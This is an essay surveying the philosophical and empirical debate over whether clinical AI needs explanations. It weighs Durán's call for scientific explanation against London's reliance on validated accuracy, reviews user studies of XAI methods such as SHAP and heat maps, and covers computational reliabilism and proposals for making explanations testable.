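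An explanation can also fail in many ways. Mattioli lists several from the philosopher David Lewis: the information may be false, true but unsupported, already known to the listener, irrelevant to the listener's concern, or presented too badly to follow. A single score would not distinguish these failures. They also require different checks, since finding falsehood means comparing the explanation with the model or the patient, while finding irrelevance means asking the listener.

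Most existing instruments for evaluating explanations rely on users' judgments. The System Causability Scale, which grew out of Holzinger and colleagues' work on causability, is a short questionnaire on which users rate an explanation. Such ratings are a sensible way to find out whether doctors could follow an explanation and fit it into their work. They cannot establish that the explanation is correct, since a doctor may sincerely report that a heat map clarified the causes when it did not.

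*A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) covers 82 studies that tested explanations on people, selected from more than 8,000 papers screened after a search of five databases. Each study used a real AI model and computer-generated explanations, and its participants had knowledge relevant to the task. Fifty-eight studies presented feature importance, and SHAP was the most common method. Only eight used counterfactual explanations.

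Nearly all the studies recruited people with medical training. Three examined how people with the relevant condition dealt with explanations, and one concerned auditing a model, so the studies provide little evidence about what patients or regulators need. The studies averaged 34.5 participants. Of the 41 purely quantitative studies, 21 had 16 participants or fewer, which the reviewers consider too few for meaningful conclusions.

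Studies measured understanding most often (33 studies), followed closely by trust. Seventeen studies measured understanding only by asking participants whether they understood, although people tend to overestimate this. In one interview study, most of the experts found the graphics easy to read but did not understand how the model behaved. The reviewers list only one study that measured whether an explanation correctly described the model's reasoning. Developers can run such checks without users, and the review excluded evaluations done that way, so it doesn't show how common they are. But when doctors reported trusting or understanding an explanation, the same study almost never established whether the explanation was right.

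The review also has a measure called "explanation power", which is close to the opposite of what Durán wants, despite its name. In an earlier framework, it meant whether the reasons helped the user understand what information the model had used. After reading the studies, Donoso-Guzmán and colleagues redefined it as whether the reasons can make the user accept the prediction, because researchers were measuring that. Six studies recorded how much users' own predictions changed after they saw the explanation. By this measure, an explanation that persuades a doctor to accept a warning is equally powerful whether the warning is correct or a false alarm.

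Testing what users can do is more informative. Páez describes an experiment by Jasper van der Waa and colleagues, who asked participants to identify the factor that determined a system's advice and then to predict its advice in new situations. Counterfactual explanations improved neither ability compared with no explanation. Rules helped participants identify the factor but not predict the advice. In another study, heat maps helped participants very little in predicting a network's output for new images.

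These tests suit how-explanations, since someone who can predict a model's behaviour has learned something about the model. To test an explanation of why a patient's kidneys are failing, researchers would have to find out whether treating the supposed cause changes patients' outcomes.

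## Whether doctors need scientific explanations or only reliable results

A doctor may see little need to know why a treatment works if it reliably makes patients better. The philosopher Alex John London applies this reasoning to AI in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). To the demand that an expert system justify its advice with a causal model of its field, he replies that medicine often can't do this either. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) quotes his view that medicine's knowledge of causes "is in its infancy" and that "atheoretic, associationist, and opaque" decisions are common in medicine.

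London thinks that rigorous testing is often a better guide than theory. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less aggressive operations because they believed that removing as much breast tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials showed that this was false. He also points out that choosing a less accurate model because it is easier to explain puts patients at risk, since it will miss more cases or raise more false alarms. He recommends that regulators limit machine-learning systems to specific tasks on which researchers have tested their accuracy and reliability.

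The comparison with drugs has a weakness. A drug trial shows what happens to patients when doctors give the drug, whereas a model's accuracy only shows how often its predictions are correct. In one well-known case, a model treated asthma as protective against severe illness in pneumonia patients. Asthmatic patients had done well because hospitals gave them aggressive intensive care, so a doctor using the model to allocate that care could have sent home the patients who most needed it. London replies that the model was estimating the risk of death under standard care, and that even a simple system with fuller data on treatment would have learned how vulnerable these patients were. He is probably right, but someone needs causal knowledge to realise that treatment is the missing variable.

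A model's accuracy may also not carry over to another hospital. One paper in Blackman and Veerapen's review describes a model for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, that beat expert ophthalmologists during training. At a hospital in Thailand, poor lighting left it with many images it could not grade. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, add that many algorithms, unlike aspirin, change how they work over time as they receive new information. London's argument is strongest if "validated" means that researchers have tested how using the model affects patients in the kind of hospital where doctors will use it.

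### Today's patient and future patients

Pierce and colleagues accept much of London's argument when it comes to treating an individual patient. A doctor in a busy intensive care unit can't work out the mechanism behind every decision. She mostly classifies patients into groups for which certain treatments work. If a decision support system is more accurate than any other tool she has, she is justified in using it, even if the framework behind it later turns out to be wrong. But Pierce and colleagues add that while accuracy across a whole group of patients justifies using the system in general, a doctor can't tell from it when the system is wrong about an unusual patient.

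Accuracy also requires clear terms, so the 44 definitions of AKI matter. Most of the prediction models are described as using the KDIGO definition, but most of their versions of it leave out urine output, the criterion that best predicts how patients will fare. A doctor can't do much with an accuracy figure until she knows which condition the model predicts. Studies of treatments for AKI contradict one another, and Pierce and colleagues think the most likely reason is that researchers have been studying different conditions under one name. So even someone who only wants accuracy has to specify what the output means, which is part of the work Durán requires.

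Pierce and colleagues' example of dopamine supports London's position. Dopamine makes patients produce more urine, so doctors used to give it to prevent acute kidney injury (AKI). Randomised trials then found more AKI and higher mortality among patients who received it, and doctors abandoned the practice. They had been right that dopamine increases urine output, but it didn't follow that the drug protects the kidneys. Pierce and colleagues conclude that a causal explanation never justifies a treatment by itself and that trials are always necessary.

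Their example of an imagined drug that prevents acute kidney injury (AKI) in septic patients, however, suggests that reliable predictions are not always enough. A model might predict very accurately which of these patients will die, with AKI among its best predictors. But researchers couldn't infer from that accuracy how many deaths the drug would prevent, which they would want to know before spending years developing it.

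This is why Pierce and colleagues think future patients need scientific explanation. They also expect it to improve accuracy in the long run. For example, a model that has learned to associate lung disease with a particular type of X-ray machine may fail in a hospital with different machines. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch argues that data alone can reveal causes if the dataset contains every relevant factor in every potentially relevant combination and background conditions are stable. Pierce and colleagues accept this in theory, but reply that doctors can never be sure their data are that complete and need a causal model to know which factors are relevant.

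The division between today's patient and future ones does not always hold. If today's patient is unusual, the doctor may need to know why the system put that patient in a certain group, as Pierce and colleagues acknowledge. Still, they seem right that a hospital can reasonably use an accurate system now while researchers look for the causes.

### Computational reliabilism

Durán also has an account of when to believe a computer's result, and it doesn't require an explanation. He and Nico Formanek proposed computational reliabilism in 2018 for computer simulations. According to this account, a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable simulation. Buijsman and Durán note that the account can be extended to machine learning. If the kidney model raises an alert and a doctor therefore believes that her patient is at high risk, her belief is justified if the model is reliable,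 whether or not she can follow its calculation.

Reliability here means more than being right often enough. Durán and Formanek list several indicators that support a claim of reliability. The examples in the right-hand column are invented.

| Reliability indicator | Example for the kidney model |
| --- | --- |
| Verification and validation | Engineers check that the code does what they designed it to do, and compare its predictions with what happened to patients |
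| Robustness analysis | Small errors in a patient's recorded weight barely change the estimate |
| History of successful and unsuccessful implementations | Similar models have worked in some hospitals and failed in others |
| Expert knowledge | Kidney specialists judge that the inputs and outputs make medical sense |

Buijsman and Durán concede that the account does not specify how to combine these indicators or which cases a model is reliable for. They mention a neural network for climate modelling that could not handle sea-surface temperatures more than 4 degrees above those in its training data. A kidney model that does well with adults might similarly fail with children, and a doctor would need to know that before relying on it.

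In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma apply these ideas to medicine and argue that black-box algorithms pose less of an epistemic problem than many scholars believe. They use "transparency" to mean procedures that make the inner workings of a black box interpretable to people. They object that such a procedure is itself an algorithm, so the problem of opacity moves to a second algorithm. If a doctor doesn't trust the kidney model and runs LIME to check it, she has to decide whether to trust LIME. Evidence of reliability can end this regress because she can assess that evidence without seeing inside either algorithm.

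Durán and Jongsma appeal to the ethical principle that a doctor may give a treatment only if she has reliable knowledge that it is likely to benefit the patient. A reliable algorithm can help supply that knowledge, but the doctor still has to consider what the patient values and draw on her own expertise before acting. Durán and Jongsma also think she can be responsible for using a device she doesn't fully understand, as doctors already are with MRI scanners. Blackman and Veerapen find this comparison weak because the radiologists who interpret the scans understand the physics. They prefer to compare black-box AI with clinical guidelines, in which about half the recommendations rest on expert opinion alone.

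Véliz and colleagues object that being justified in believing an algorithm's output does not by itself justify acting on it. Several commentators questioned the merits of computational reliabilism as an alternative to transparency and worried that it is necessary but not sufficient for trust. Durán and Jongsma address both concerns in *Response to our reviewers*.

### Do reliability and explanation compete?

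Durán defended black boxes and demanded scientific explanations in the same year, but the two positions are compatible. Durán and Jongsma write that abandoning explanation "defeats much of the purpose of implementing AI in medical practice". Computational reliabilism concerns whether a doctor should believe an output, while sXAI concerns why the output is the case. For example, biologists have good reason to believe most of the predictions of AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, but the predictions don't explain how proteins fold.

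On this reconstruction of Durán's account, reliability usually comes first. A why-explanation requires a true output, and evidence that a mole classifier is reliable gives the dermatologist reason to think its output is true. Explanation can then strengthen the case for reliability, because specialists who know how sepsis injures kidneys can better judge whether a model will work on new patients.

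A hospital may have to choose between an opaque model and a less accurate one that its doctors understand. London would choose the more accurate model. Holm (2023) argues in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine* that validation isn't enough when doctor and patient are supposed to decide together. He takes an example from Jens Christian Bjerring and Jacob Busch, in which an opaque system recommends that a breast cancer patient have both breasts removed. The doctor can tell her that the system is usually right and what side effects to expect, but not why this treatment is likely to work better for her than the alternatives.

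Blackman and Veerapen reply that a doctor with other medical knowledge to go on can use the recommendation as one piece of evidence and explain her own reasoning to the patient, while a doctor without such knowledge couldn't assess the system's explanation anyway. But an explanation can direct the doctor to something she is able to check. If she finds that the system relied on a scan belonging to someone else, she can reject the recommendation even if she can't assess the rest of the system's reasoning. Holm's example does show that the patient wants more than a how-explanation. She wants to know why surgery would be best for her, and a list of the features that influenced the model wouldn't tell her.

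### Making explanations testable

Both sides of the debate cite scurvy. Pierce and colleagues use it to illustrate London's view, since citrus fruit probably saved thousands of sailors before anyone knew how it worked. Boge and Mosig (2024), in *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, use the later history to support the opposite view. James Lind's trial had shown that lemons cured scurvy, but the remedy kept failing and nobody understood why. Boiling the juice or letting it touch copper ruined it, and limes worked less well than lemons. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to cheap synthetic vitamin C.

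Boge and Mosig agree with London that effectiveness comes first, because there is no point in looking for the mechanism of a treatment that doesn't work. But they think unexplained failures eventually undermine trust in a treatment, and they expect the same of AI. They cite a pneumonia-detection system that had learned to recognise images from an emergency-room X-ray device, because pneumonia was more common in those images. Its predictions looked good on the original data for a reason that would not hold in other clinics.

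In *Put it to the Test*, Boge and Mosig propose holding explanations from XAI to the standards of scientific ones, which means that they must make testable predictions. They describe a study by Schuhmacher and colleagues in which a neural network classified tissue images as tumorous or tumour-free. A map of the network's activity highlighted certain regions. One hypothesis was that these regions contained tumour, and another was that the network was responding to something irrelevant, such as bright pixels. The image alone could not show which was right, so the researchers stained the tissue to locate the tumour independently. The results agreed with the tumour hypothesis.

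Boge and Mosig use a measure of explanatory power from Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger to describe such tests. For a hypothesis H and new evidence E, with all earlier evidence taken as given, it is

[P(H | E) − P(H | not-E)] / [P(H | E) + P(H | not-E)].

The measure runs from −1 to 1. Suppose the tumour hypothesis would have a probability of 0.9 if the stain matched the map and 0.1 if it did not. Its explanatory power with respect to a match is then (0.9 − 0.1) / (0.9 + 0.1) = 0.8. If bright pixels are the only alternative, that hypothesis scores −0.8, so a match counts heavily against it. (These numbers are invented.)

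This could be one of the measures of explanatory power that Durán wants, but it can't identify explanations by itself. High creatinine would score well as an explanation of acute kidney injury, even though it is only a sign of the injury. Somebody first has to establish that H is the sort of thing that could explain E, which brings back the disagreement about the explanatory relation.

The staining experiment also explains the network's behaviour rather than the cancer, as Boge and Mosig acknowledge. In their second case, a network identified tumours with defective DNA repair, and its heat maps highlighted mucus-rich regions. Pathologists already knew of a mechanism linking such regions to these tumours. They needed it to interpret the heat maps, so the maps could not serve as a new test of the mechanism.

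Their third case, from pharmacology, comes closer to what Durán wants. Feldmann and colleagues wanted to know what allows some compounds to act on two biological targets instead of one. Models trained on one pair of targets usually did no better than guessing on another pair, which suggested that no general structural feature was responsible. The researchers then used Shapley values, the basis of SHAP, to look for groups of atoms that mattered for particular pairs. Boge and Mosig think the resulting explanations are about the compounds themselves, and chemists can test them with further evidence. A feature attribution method can therefore contribute to a scientific explanation, as long as researchers treat its output as a hypothesis.

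Doctors can't always run such tests. A counterfactual explanation might imply that a patient would be healthy if a gene or a part of an organ were different, but nobody can change only that to check.

### What post-hoc explanations are good for

Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring set a less demanding standard for explanations in their 2025 paper, *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*. They accept that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model's reasoning, and they report much of the evidence against them. One study found that explanation methods produced reassuring results even for untrained models. In another, explanations with no real content led to similar levels of self-reported trust as genuine ones. Others found that explanations sometimes increased automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine instead of seeking more information, or made people and AI perform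 worse together.

They argue that an approximate explanation can still help. In a study by Senoner and colleagues, radiologists working with a black-box AI were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions when its output came with highlighted images. The radiologists were more likely to follow the AI when it was right and to overrule it when it was wrong. Hatherley and colleagues also cite an experiment in which explanations helped people predict how a model's output would change with its input, though the experiments that Páez describes had less encouraging results.

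They add that people rely on human experts' explanations even though these are often biased and don't match how the experts reached their judgments. That is true, but a doctor can ask a colleague follow-up questions, which she can't do with a heat map. To reduce overreliance, they suggest making users wait 30 seconds or commit to their own judgment before seeing the AI's advice. They also recommend telling doctors how developers designed and tested the system.

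All of this is consistent with Durán's account. A highlighted image that helps a radiologist find a lesion is worth having even if it doesn't explain why the lesion is there. But the 4.7 points are not evidence that the image was a correct explanation, since the image may have helped just by making the radiologists look in the right place.

### Several kinds of causation

Mattioli and Pelillo argue that medicine uses several models of causation, depending on whether the aim is to explain, predict or intervene. They therefore reject the suggestion that it does without causes. For example, Ren Zong Qiu describes most diseases as the result of a "web of causation" in which genetic, environmental, social and behavioural factors interact. On this view, a doctor trying to prevent heart disease can intervene at several points without having to find a sole cause.

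Federica Russo and Jon Williamson require two kinds of evidence for a causal claim in medicine, a mechanism and a statistical dependence. Doctors had a plausible mechanism for dopamine but no trials showing that it protected kidneys. Lithium is the reverse case, because trials support its use for bipolar disorder but nobody has established how it works. A strict reading of Russo and Williamson would imply that doctors cannot yet claim that lithium causes patients' improvement. Boge and Mosig hold that randomised trials can establish causation without a known mechanism. Their view fits medical practice better, though knowing the mechanism would still help doctors predict when lithium will fail.

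Mattioli and Pelillo conclude that explanations should support intervention and suit their users, and that researchers should test whether explanations increase justified trust or only confidence. They think a feature attribution may be enough to communicate a risk, but that justifying a treatment requires a counterfactual or mechanistic explanation. One system they favour produces a minimally altered version of a chest X-ray that would have changed the system's diagnosis of pneumonia. This is more informative than a heat map, but because the system alters only the image, it does not show which treatment would clear the patient's lungs. It therefore only partly meets their requirement that explanations support intervention.

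### Where the dispute stands

Blackman and Veerapen searched six databases in May 2024 and analysed 34 publications that argued for or against the need for explainability in clinical AI. They found no consensus and no trend towards one over the six years the papers covered. London was the most prominent opponent of requiring explainability. Luciano Floridi supported it and wanted to add explicability to the four established principles of biomedical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice).

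Their conclusion is close to London's. They think the arguments count against black boxes that make decisions on their own, but not against those that advise a doctor. They point out that by some estimates up to two-thirds of patients never get a biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms. They say many arguments for explainability wrongly assume that a doctor who uses a black box will let it decide or will ignore all other evidence.

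They also offer a mathematical argument that explainability can't improve performance. Explainable algorithms are a subset of all algorithms, so the best explainable one can at most equal the best one overall. This is correct, but the two may perform equally well, and developers can choose only among the models they have built. Cynthia Rudin argues that interpretable models are often more stable in new settings. The argument also covers only the algorithm, while patients are affected by how doctors use it. Blackman and Veerapen cite evidence that doctors struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, which can mislead them, so the most accurate algorithm may not lead to the best decisions.

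Their review mostly concerns how-explanations, because they define explainability as being able to understand why a system reached its decision. They consider whether explanations could lead to scientific discoveries, but call this tangential because the main purpose of clinical AI is to complement care. Pierce and colleagues think the most compelling reason to want explanations is the chance to learn about causes and so improve future care.
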